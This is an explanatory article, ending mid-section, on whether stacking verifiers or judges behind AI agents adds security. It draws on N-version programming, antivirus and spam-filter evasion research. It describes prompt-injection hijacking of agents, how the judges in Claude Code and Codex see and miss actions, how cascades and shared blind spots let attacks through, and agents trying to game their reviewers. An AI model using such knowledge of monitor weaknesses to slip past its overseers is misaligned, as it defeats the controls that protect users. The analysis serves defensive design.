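# Does stacking a verifier on an agent add security or a single shared weakness?

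## What is a verifier behind an agent, and what is it meant to buy?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things like read files, send messages or run programs. It chooses its own next step until it has finished the user's task. A verifier is any component that checks an agent's input, output or action and can block it. Some verifiers are plain rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. Others are classifiers, models that sort material into harmful and harmless. A verifier that is itself a language model is usually called a judge. Anthropic and OpenAI both shipped judges with their coding agents in 2026, largely to replace the person who would otherwise approve each risky action.

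Suppose an agent reads its owner's email and can run commands on the owner's computer. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to download a program from an unfamiliar address and run it. The agent receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one body of text, with nothing that reliably marks which part to obey, so it may do as the stranger asks. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 account of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a very similar case in which the agent had command-line access to a Linux machine and the planted task was to download and run a program from an untrusted address.

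A verifier is a judge that receives each of the agent's commands before it runs, and approves or blocks it. For a stranger's planted instruction to succeed, the agent has to follow it and the judge has to approve the resulting command. The agent's own tendency to refuse such instructions is already one check, though nobody built it as a detector, and the judge adds a second.

### Where checks sit and how their verdicts combine

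An input check would scan the stranger's email before the agent reads it, an output check would inspect the summary that goes back to the owner, and an action check would inspect the command. In this example, the output check would examine an innocent summary after the program had already run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, warns that when several agents hand work to one another, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. It recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

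Any check makes two kinds of error: misses, where it lets through a harmful input or action, and false alarms, where it blocks a harmless one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) models a check as a judge that scores each proposed action and a gate that compares the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Several checks that guard the same system form a stack, and each check is a layer. If all the layers receive the same input and a rule combines their verdicts, the stack is an ensemble. The any-alarm rule blocks an input if at least one layer flags it, while majority voting blocks it only if most layers do. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The any-alarm rule then lets through 0.1% of the harmful cases but blocks about 14% of the harmless ones. A majority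 vote lets through 2.8% and blocks about 0.7%.

A cascade runs its checks one after another, and an earlier verdict decides whether a later check runs at all. This saves money, since most traffic never reaches the expensive stage, but the later check can weaken security instead of adding to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage judge. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged and may clear it. An action runs if either stage clears it, so an attacker needs to get past only one. The slower stage exists to remove false alarms, and on harmful actions it can only add to the filter's misses.

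### Two current deployments

That judge is part of auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The setting became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. According to the current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own allow and deny rules. It then allows most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, which is the model Claude Sonnet 5 by default. A separate probe scans incoming material before the agent reads it.

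In the requests Claude Code sends, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the results of the agent's tools, so the stranger's email never reaches it directly. Anthropic also withheld the agent's prose so that it could not lead the judge to a bad decision. But if the agent acts on a job the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

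OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the machine with limits on files and network access. A request to cross that boundary can go to a reviewer, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job". Routine actions inside the sandbox get no review. The reviewer sees tool outputs, so it has more context than the one in Claude Code, but text from the stranger's email can also reach it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is separate because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, and it may come to treat an approval step as another obstacle. Google gives its reviewer less context than either company does. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes a critic model in the Chrome browser that receives only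 the metadata of each proposed action.

### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking is based on simple arithmetic. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are unrelated, the second check misses 10% of what the first let through, so 1% of harmful cases get past both.

The strongest argument for stacking checks is that it can be easier than building one very good check. Cutting the share of harmful actions missed from 10% to 1% with a single check requires one that is ten times better, which may be beyond anyone's ability. Two checks that each miss 10% also reach 1% if their miss rates multiply, and a third brings the figure down to 0.1%. False alarms only add up, so two checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions block at most 2% between them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) applies this calculation to real components. A layer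 of fixed rules that misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a judge that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4% if their errors multiplied.

Multiplying the two layers' failure rates assumes that their failures are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that this zero correlation is a special case, and that advocates of stacking tend to infer it from how different the mechanisms look, without measuring it. If the failures overlap somewhat, the second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits, but it helps less than multiplication predicts.

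Anthropic's engineers write that the input probe and the judge "compound," because a planted instruction has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that the judge, which never received the instruction, allows. This closes one route to a shared failure, but others remain, such as a harmful command that would look reasonable to almost any language model.

### Miss rates and attack cost

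The claim that the attacker's work also multiplies is different from this arithmetic, though the two are easily confused. When Google described Chrome's layered defences in December 2025, it said the aim was to make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". That aim concerns attack cost, meaning the attempts, time, money or changes to the input that an attacker needs to get through.

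A miss rate is measured on a fixed set of cases. For example, a tester might run a thousand hostile emails past the stack and count how many get through. A real attacker can send a different email, and one who adapts the attack to the defence can succeed far more often than the measured rate. When CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

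The two checks described earlier each miss 10%, and their misses are unrelated. An attacker who picks blindly from the thousand emails needs about 10 tries on average to pass one check and about 100 to pass both, so the second check multiplies the effort by ten. If the attacker can tell which check blocked an email, and can get past one without undoing the work on the other, the total is closer to 20 tries. If the checks share a weakness, one solution gets past both, and the total stays at about 10. All of these outcomes are compatible with the same 1% combined miss rate on the fixed set, which contains only the emails that somebody thought to include. The problem of shared weaknesses was familiar well before language models. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite papers by Biggio, Fumera and Roli from 2010 and 2014 for the point that an attacker who targets a property the classifiers have in common beats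 the whole group with the effort needed to beat one.

The fixed set can also make the stack look weaker than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that inputs that satisfy every layer at once may be much rarer than separate tests of each layer suggest, which would make the stack harder to beat. They measure failures on shared inputs separately from an attacker's success against the whole stack. Yang's experiment had no adaptive attacker, and Yang says the results are "not a worst-case statement".

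Attack cost depends, too, on arrangements that no miss rate records. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its judge has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Codex breaks off the turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Such limits make attempts scarce without making the judge any more accurate, though they do little about a stranger who can write to many different owners. Attempts are worth rationing. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. (Twenty-five unrelated tries at 57% would have succeeded almost every time. Presumably some of the tasks were hard on every try, so multiplication fails here as well, this time to the defender's benefit.)

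### What spam and malware can and cannot tell

Judges that guard agents are a new product, and the published record of attacks on them is short. Spam filters and malware detectors have faced opponents with money at stake for more than two decades, and researchers have studied evasion for most of that time. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that malware authors typically built a new version, tested it offline against antivirus products and adjusted it until it got through, and that an underground market sold evasion as a service. Microsoft responded in part by hosting detection models on its own servers, so attackers had to either skip the testing or do it where Microsoft could watch. This makes attacks harder even if the models miss as much malware as before.

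These systems also stack their checks. Microsoft's Defender antivirus, for example, is a cascade that runs several engines on the user's machine and passes unknown files to the cloud for closer examination. In a hard case, several checks can all correctly suspect a file without reaching the threshold for blocking it, as happened with the ransomware described in Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017). A user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update. The scanner on the machine found the file suspicious and queried the cloud, where several models also found it suspicious, but not with a high enough probability to block it.

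The comparison has limits. An attacker can alter a malicious program or an advertisement only so far, because the program still has to run and do its damage and the advertisement still has to sell something. An instruction to an agent can take almost any wording. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks" among the open difficulties of testing. A judge also takes its own instructions in the same language as the material it inspects, so it might follow instructions in an email, which a filter that counts suspicious words can't do.

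Unlike a spam message, which stays the same after a filter rejects it, a blocked coding agent gets the refusal back, often with a reason, and looks for another way to finish the job. The new way is usually safer, as intended, but Trębacz and colleagues also monitor for cases in which Codex tries to game its reviewer.

The most serious difference is that the agent and judge may be the same model. If the default judge in Claude Code is unavailable, the session's own model normally takes over the reviewing, so one model can propose a command and then approve it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) argues that independence is a property of a pair of roles, not of one component. The same verifier can be independent of one agent and closely tied to another, depending on how much training data, model ancestry and tooling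 the verifier and agent share. A judge that misses 10% of harmful commands overall may miss far more of those that the agent it checks has been fooled into writing.

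## When do two checks miss the same things?

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful cases get past both. That share rises as their misses overlap more. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing and 10% get past.

### One formula for any pair

Statisticians usually express this overlap as a correlation. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same cases. For two checks that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both let through, as

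joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under the multiplication argument, and the next term corrects for overlap. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 9%, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus ρ times 9%. That gives 1% at ρ = 0, 4.6% at ρ = 0.4 and 10% at ρ = 1.

Even at a correlation of 0.4, the second check is worth having because it stops a little over half of what the first lets through. But anyone who expected a joint miss rate of 1% will see more than four times as many misses.

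The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation, but ρ is easy to misread. Suppose one check misses 10% of cases, including all of the 1% that a better check misses. The weaker check then adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.3. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so correlations from different pairs of checks can't be compared directly. The formula also assumes that both checks receive the same input, which is false in a stack where one layer rewrites the prompt before the next reads it.

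A given correlation ρ raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checks are good than when they are poor. If two checks each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%. If they each miss 0.1%, the same correlation raises it from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. It is often clearer to divide the observed joint miss rate by the product of the two individual miss rates. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for a model that writes code and a model that checks it, dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted separately. A ratio of 1 means independence, and anything higher means that the two models share blind spots.

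### Why separate work produces shared failures

Software engineers worked on this problem long before agents ran on language models. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Safety systems often use a stricter arrangement. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes protection systems for industrial plants in which either of two separate channels can order a shutdown on its own. Under this any-alarm rule, the system misses an emergency only when both channels miss it.

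Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by separate teams would tend to fail together, even if the teams had no contact. This weakened the hope that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Their model starts from everyone who might have written the program. For each possible input, some share of these people would have written a program that gets it wrong. Call that share the difficulty of the input, θ (theta). Now pick two of the programmers at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the numbers are the same, and the difference is the variance:

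joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of a single program. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally hard, which is true of hardly any real task.

The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose half of all harmful cases are obvious enough that neither check misses them, and each check misses 20% of the other half. Each check then misses 10% of cases overall. They both miss the same 4% of the hard half (20% of 20%), which is 2% of all cases. That is twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, even though neither check influences the other and ρ is only 0.11. When the first check misses a case, the case must be hard, so the second check has a 20% chance of missing it too, rather than 10%.

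Each extra check helps less as the misses become more concentrated in a few cases. In every row of this table, a single check misses 10% of harmful cases.

| How the misses are spread | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss | ρ between two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every kind of case | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20% of the harder half | 2% | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| 50% of the hardest fifth | 5% | 2.5% | 0.44 |
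| All of the hardest tenth | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The error can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying 0.58% by itself gives 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred.

Majority voting can also do worse than a single program on hard inputs. If 60% of the possible programs get an input wrong, a vote among three of them gets it wrong about 65% of the time, by Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Under the any-alarm rule, three checks that each miss such a case 60% of the time would all miss it 22% of the time. Adding a check under that rule can raise the number of false alarms, but not the number of misses.

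### Choosing checks that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same pool, so whatever is hard for one team is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Teams might have to use different programming languages or ways of testing, for example, and an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so in theory two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

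In the earlier example, both checks miss 20% of the harder half. If the second check instead catches everything in that half but misses 20% of the easier half, each check still misses 10% overall, but nothing gets past both.

It would be unwise to count on a negative correlation, because according to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody could currently justify assuming one in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for the set that programmers had written in the ordinary way and negative for the set from an experiment with planted errors, which the 2001 review calls rather contrived.

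A weaker second check can catch more of what the first one misses if its own misses are unrelated. If two checks each miss 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% gets past both. If the second check instead misses 20%, but its misses are unrelated to the first's, only 2% gets past both. But an unrelated check that misses 60% would let 6% past both, which is worse than the correlated pair. Littlewood and colleagues describe a case where the best pair contains neither of the two methods that are best on their own.

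Making the checks different can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. The question already mattered in practice. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

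Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students each write the same program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat and signal whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

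They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a twenty-eighth program, which had already been through several million tests in earlier work. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

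Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than chance would produce and others were nearly independent, even though the two programs in each pair were written on opposite sides of the country. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 of those cases, where independence predicts less than one joint failure. The same Irvine program shared 325 failures with another Virginia program, where chance would have produced about two, although the correlation for this pair is only 0.22. But the least reliable program, which failed 9,656 times, shared just 15 failures with one of the Virginia programs, close to the 11 that chance would produce.

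Knight and Leveson also traced some of the causes. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. That mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. But a shared mistake does not always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

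The students' accounts fit the difficulty model. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were "surprisingly similar". Even the programmer with the most experience in this type of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The extra programs still helped. Averaged over all possible groups of three, a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of cases, roughly seventeen times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. But the groups varied a lot, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

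### The dispute over the experiment

The result started an argument that was still going nearly five years later. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

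Avizienis mainly objected that the students had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and Lyu cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults discovered before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that the important measure is whether programs fail on the same input, not whether they contain identical faults. In their own experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also doubted that more testing would help much. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures.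 A likely reason is that test designers overlook the same awkward cases as programmers.

The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position came from a NASA-led project that produced twenty programs at four universities. Its development method was close to the one that UCLA recommended, and Kelly himself was on the team, but the programs again did not fail independently. Voting still helped a great deal, as the average failure rate was 0.6% for a single program and 0.02% for a group of three.

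Joseph pointed out that if two programs out of three fail but give different wrong answers, the vote produces no majority, which at least shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson counted such cases as failures of the whole system, since it had not done its job. The difference between matching and differing wrong answers matters for programs with many possible outputs, but it doesn't help with stacked verifiers. A verifier can only approve or block, so two verifiers that both miss a harmful action have given the same wrong answer.

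People assumed independence instead of measuring it partly because measuring it takes so many tests when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. For one in ten thousand, the number is 46,000. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Verifiers for agents are far below that level of reliability. By the same arithmetic, about 460 harmful cases with no joint miss would support a claim, at 99% confidence, that two checks both miss less than 1% of harmful cases, provided that the test cases resemble what the system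 meets in use.

Language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions of a program easy to produce. Ghanem reports that two preprints from 2026 repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure.

### When the inputs come from an attacker

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that this reasoning about programmers' accidental mistakes also applies to security, even though attacks are deliberate. The attacker may know exactly what the next attack will be, but to the defender it is as uncertain as the next unusual radar echo.

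Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, the share of attacks that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their chances of missing each attack. Littlewood and Strigini expect detectors to miss attacks more often than well-tested programs fail, because a detection method has natural limits even when its code is free of bugs. But those limits also make the overlap easier to predict, because a defender who knows which clues each detector relies on can make a reasonable guess at the attacks it will miss.

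Running two detectors on separate machines removes some common causes of failure, and using different algorithms should remove more. A further step, called tailored diversity, is to pick each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. This requires miss rates for each type of attack, but published tests often gave only an overall average.

How often two detectors miss the same attack depends on which types of attack each one misses, as well as on their overall miss rates. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and detector A misses 2% of one type and 30% of the other. Detector B has the same miss rates, and detector C has the reverse. All three miss 16% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, 4.5% of attacks get past both A and B, but only 0.6% get past both A and C.

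The attacker also controls the mix, and one who sends only the type that A and B handle badly gets past both 9% of the time. Changing the mix doesn't help against A and C, because each type gets past both checks 0.6% of the time. The attacker's choice can even lower the correlation while making the defence worse. In the example where each check misses 20% of the harder half, an attacker who sends only hard cases gets past both checks 4% of the time, up from 2%. The misses are independent within those cases, so ρ drops from 0.11 to zero. The measured correlation therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the two checks.

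Littlewood and Strigini apply the same caution to the effort an attack requires. The internet's domain name system depends on thirteen root servers and survives as long as one of them works. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, thirteen servers take thirteen times the work of one. If all thirteen run software with the same hidden defect, the extra servers add almost no work. And if corrupting one server lets the attacker subvert the rest undetected, each added server gives the attacker another way into the system.

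### Ten antivirus engines on a year of malware

Overlap among working detectors can be observed directly in antivirus software. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) describes a system that sends each new file on a network to a central service, which runs many detection engines side by side. The design borrows from N-version programming and is called "N-version protection".

They tested ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007, using detection data updated the day after collection ended. For each group size from one to ten engines, they averaged the detection rates of all possible combinations. The table gives the results for samples from the most recent three months, counting a file as missed only if no engine in the group flagged it. The last column shows the product of the engines' individual miss rates.

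| Engines | Files missed | Files missed if the engines were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% | less than 0.0001% |

A second engine cuts the misses by more than half, but two independent engines would do much better, and the gap grows quickly as more engines are added. Ten independent engines would have missed fewer than one file in a million, while the real ten missed about one in thirty. The average correlation between two engines is only about 0.3, but with many layers even that much overlap makes the real miss rate far higher than the product of the individual rates.

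The difficulty model predicts this pattern. On average, an engine caught 74% of all the files but only about 53% of those that another engine had missed. A third engine caught about 35% of the files that two had missed, and a tenth caught about 6% of those that nine had missed. Each engine is left with a harder set of files than the one before it.

Brand-new files were hard for every antivirus vendor at once, partly because engines of the time relied heavily on signatures, patterns that a vendor writes after obtaining a sample. A single engine detected 82% of the full year's malware but only 52% of day-old samples. With ten engines, the figures were 98% and 88%. When Oberheide and colleagues replayed a year of updates for McAfee's engine, it took an average of 48 days to start detecting the samples it eventually caught. Extra engines help because vendors don't all obtain a sample on the same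 day, but they can't detect a file that no vendor has seen and that resembles nothing in the vendors' records.

The choice of engines mattered as much as the number. On samples from the final week, the best group of three detected 93.6% and the worst detected 69.1%, less than the best single engine (about 79%). The best group was the three engines with the highest individual scores, so picking the strongest detectors would have worked here. Those three still missed many of the same files. Together they missed 6.4%, when they would have missed about 1.1% if their misses had been independent.

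The collection contained only malware, so it can't be used to measure false-alarm rates. Shared errors make detection worse, but they reduce the total number of false alarms. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of harmless files, the any-alarm rule blocks almost 10% when their mistakes are unrelated and only 5% when they make the same ones. During a trial on a university campus, several of the engines flagged the same harmless program, a remote-control tool that a network administrator was using for ordinary work. Under the any-alarm rule, one engine's mistake would have been enough to flag the program, so the other engines' agreement did no further harm to users.

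Malware authors may have caused some of the overlap in missed files, since Microsoft described them testing their malware offline. Some of the files that all ten engines missed may have been hard to detect because they were new, and others because their authors had already checked them against several of the same engines. The detection rates don't distinguish between these two causes.

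## Does a second filter multiply a spammer's work or add to it?

Combining spam filters works well on ordinary spam. In *On-line Spam Filter Fusion*, Lynam and Cormack (2006) combined the results of 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 emails. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, the best single filter missed 3.78% of the spam and a simple vote missed 1.66%. As with antivirus engines, the first filters added help most. On the largest of their four collections, the best single filter missed 10.3%, a pair missed 4.4% and a group of 23 missed 3.8%.

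But nobody had written those emails to get past the combination. A spammer who knows about both filters can keep changing a message until it passes. How much work a second filter adds depends on what the spammer can find out and on whether the two filters rely on the same evidence.

### Multiply, add or nothing extra

In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 10% of hostile emails, an attacker needed about 100, 20 or 10 tries to beat both, depending on the attacker's situation. The same three cases apply to spam filters. The work multiplies for a spammer who sends variations of a message blindly and learns only whether each one reached the inbox. A variation that beats only one filter looks like any other failure, so the spammer throws it away.

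A second filter adds to a spammer's work rather than multiplying it if the spammer can tell which filter blocked the message, and if changing the message to beat the second filter doesn't undo what beat the first. If every message that beats the stricter filter also beats the other, the other filter adds no work.

A flaw in home Wi-Fi routers, made public in 2011, let attackers guess the two halves of a PIN separately, so the numbers of tries added instead of multiplying. Wi-Fi Protected Setup lets a device join a network by sending the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are 10 million possible PINs. But according to CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), an attacker could tell when the first half was correct. Finding those four digits takes at most 10,000 tries. The second half takes at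 most 1,000 more, because its last digit follows from the rest. An attacker therefore needs at most 11,000 tries instead of 10 million, and many routers had no proper lock-out to prevent that many attempts.

An attacker could finish one half of the PIN before starting on the other, which cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 900 even though the PIN was no shorter. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, compared the flaw to an old Windows login system that treated a 14-character password as two seven-character passwords.

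A second filter multiplies a spammer's work only if the spammer can't see each filter's results, which is rarely the case. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, is open source, so anyone can run a copy and read the result of each of its tests. With a closed filter, a spammer can often open an email account that uses it and see which messages arrive.

Tries are also only one measure of a spammer's work. Another is the number of changes a message needs, and changes don't multiply. If a message needs two changes to pass one filter and three to pass another, five are enough for both, provided no change made for one filter sets off the other. If some changes work on both filters, the total is lower, but can't be less than three.

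### Hardness of evasion

By 2009, several researchers had argued, mostly from intuition, that fooling a group of detectors must be harder than fooling one. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) proposed a way to measure this difficulty. They define hardness of evasion as the smallest number of features an attacker has to change to get a message through, averaged over all spam messages. A feature is one thing a detector checks for, such as a particular word or a malformed header.

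Their model resembles SpamAssassin, which runs several hundred small tests on each email. Most tests check for a single sign of spam or of legitimate mail. Each test has a weight, and SpamAssassin blocks the email if the total weight of the tests that the email triggers reaches a threshold.

To keep the mathematics simple, the model gives every test the same weight, so a detector blocks an email if at least t tests fire. If k tests fire, the spammer has to silence k − t + 1 of them. With a threshold of 5, for example, an email that sets off seven tests needs three changes, which leaves four tests firing. An email that sets off fewer than five already passes and needs none. So for one detector:

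hardness = average over all spam of max(0, k − t + 1)

Now suppose there are several detectors, each with its own tests, under the any-alarm rule. The spammer has to silence every detector that objects, and changes that silence one do nothing to the others. The total is therefore the sum of the individual hardnesses:

total hardness = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N

This sum doesn't require the detectors to be independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Suppose two detectors miss exactly the same 10% of spam, so adding the second doesn't lower the miss rate. If they use separate tests and each takes an average of two changes to evade, evading both still takes an average of four. The changes can therefore be added even when correlated errors rule out multiplying the miss rates. Conversely, if two detectors have unrelated misses on ordinary mail but a single change evades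 both, the second adds little protection.

The work of evading each detector adds up only if the detectors have no tests in common, one alarm is enough to block an email, and silencing one test never sets off another. If two detectors share all their tests, the spammer only has to do the work of evading the stricter one. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), a companion chapter by the same authors, also assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, can change the result of any test and needs the same effort for each. Biggio and colleagues concede that the last assumption might not be true in practice.

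Splitting a filter's existing tests among several detectors leaves each one with less evidence, unlike adding a detector with new tests. Biggio and colleagues studied splitting in an imagined filter with 300 tests that each fire on 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail. They reported that the split versions were less accurate than a single detector but harder to evade.

Their formulas seem to give the opposite result for hardness. With thresholds chosen to minimise the sum of the two error rates, evading the single detector takes about 16 changes, while evading two half-sized ones takes about 12. The single detector blocks an email that sets off at least 60 of its 300 tests. Each half needs a threshold of 33 out of 150 to keep false alarms down, so a spammer can leave up to 64 tests firing (32 in each half) instead of 59. Whether splitting the evidence makes evasion harder therefore depends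 on how the original filter used that evidence.

### The SpamAssassin experiment

Splitting did make evasion harder on real mail. Biggio and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 emails, about two thirds of them spam. They trained on the first 20,000 and tested on the rest. Their single classifier weighed the results of 549 SpamAssassin tests together. For the ensembles, they divided the tests at random among several classifiers, included SpamAssassin's text classifier (which scores the words in an email) as a member, and applied the any-alarm rule.

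| Detectors | Changes needed, on average | Spam missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 3.6% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 5.2% | 0.62% |
| 10 | 3.25 | 5.7% | 0.97% |

The single classifier was the most accurate and the easiest to evade. Adding a check under the any-alarm rule can't normally increase misses, but here the ensembles replaced the single classifier instead of adding checks to it. Each member of an ensemble used only part of the evidence, and its threshold was strict enough to keep its own false alarms below 1%.

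The single classifier was probably so easy to evade because it relied on a few strong tests. In later work on the same filter, Biggio and colleagues noted that only the nine tests based on the text classifier were very good at telling spam from legitimate mail, so a trained classifier tends to give them most of the weight. A spammer who gets past those nine needs to do little else to evade it. In the ensembles, the other members did not use those tests, so a spammer who beat the text classifier still had to evade the other members.

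Going from three detectors to ten raised the total hardness by only 0.24 changes, which is about one standard deviation of the results for ten. The total still equals the sum of the individual detectors' hardness, but the average per detector fell from 1 change to about a third of one.

The amount of evidence in each email limits how much work extra detectors can add. The average test fired on about 1% of spam, so a typical spam email set off roughly six of the 549 tests. A spammer never has to avoid more tests than the email sets off, no matter how many detectors share them. With ten detectors, many find no evidence of spam, or too little to raise an alarm, so they add nothing to the spammer's work. A new detector would add more if it used evidence that the existing tests ignore.

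A second version of the experiment, in the companion chapter, fixed the number of features the spammer could change in each email. With one change allowed, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam, while ensembles of three and eleven detectors missed between 35% and 45%.

Biggio and colleagues also studied what happens when a defender adds new tests. They sorted 619 SpamAssassin tests into six groups and switched on one group at a time, without changing the existing weights or threshold. They measured the spammer's effort by how far an email's score had to fall, and assumed that the spammer would give up on an email if this effort exceeded a fixed gain.

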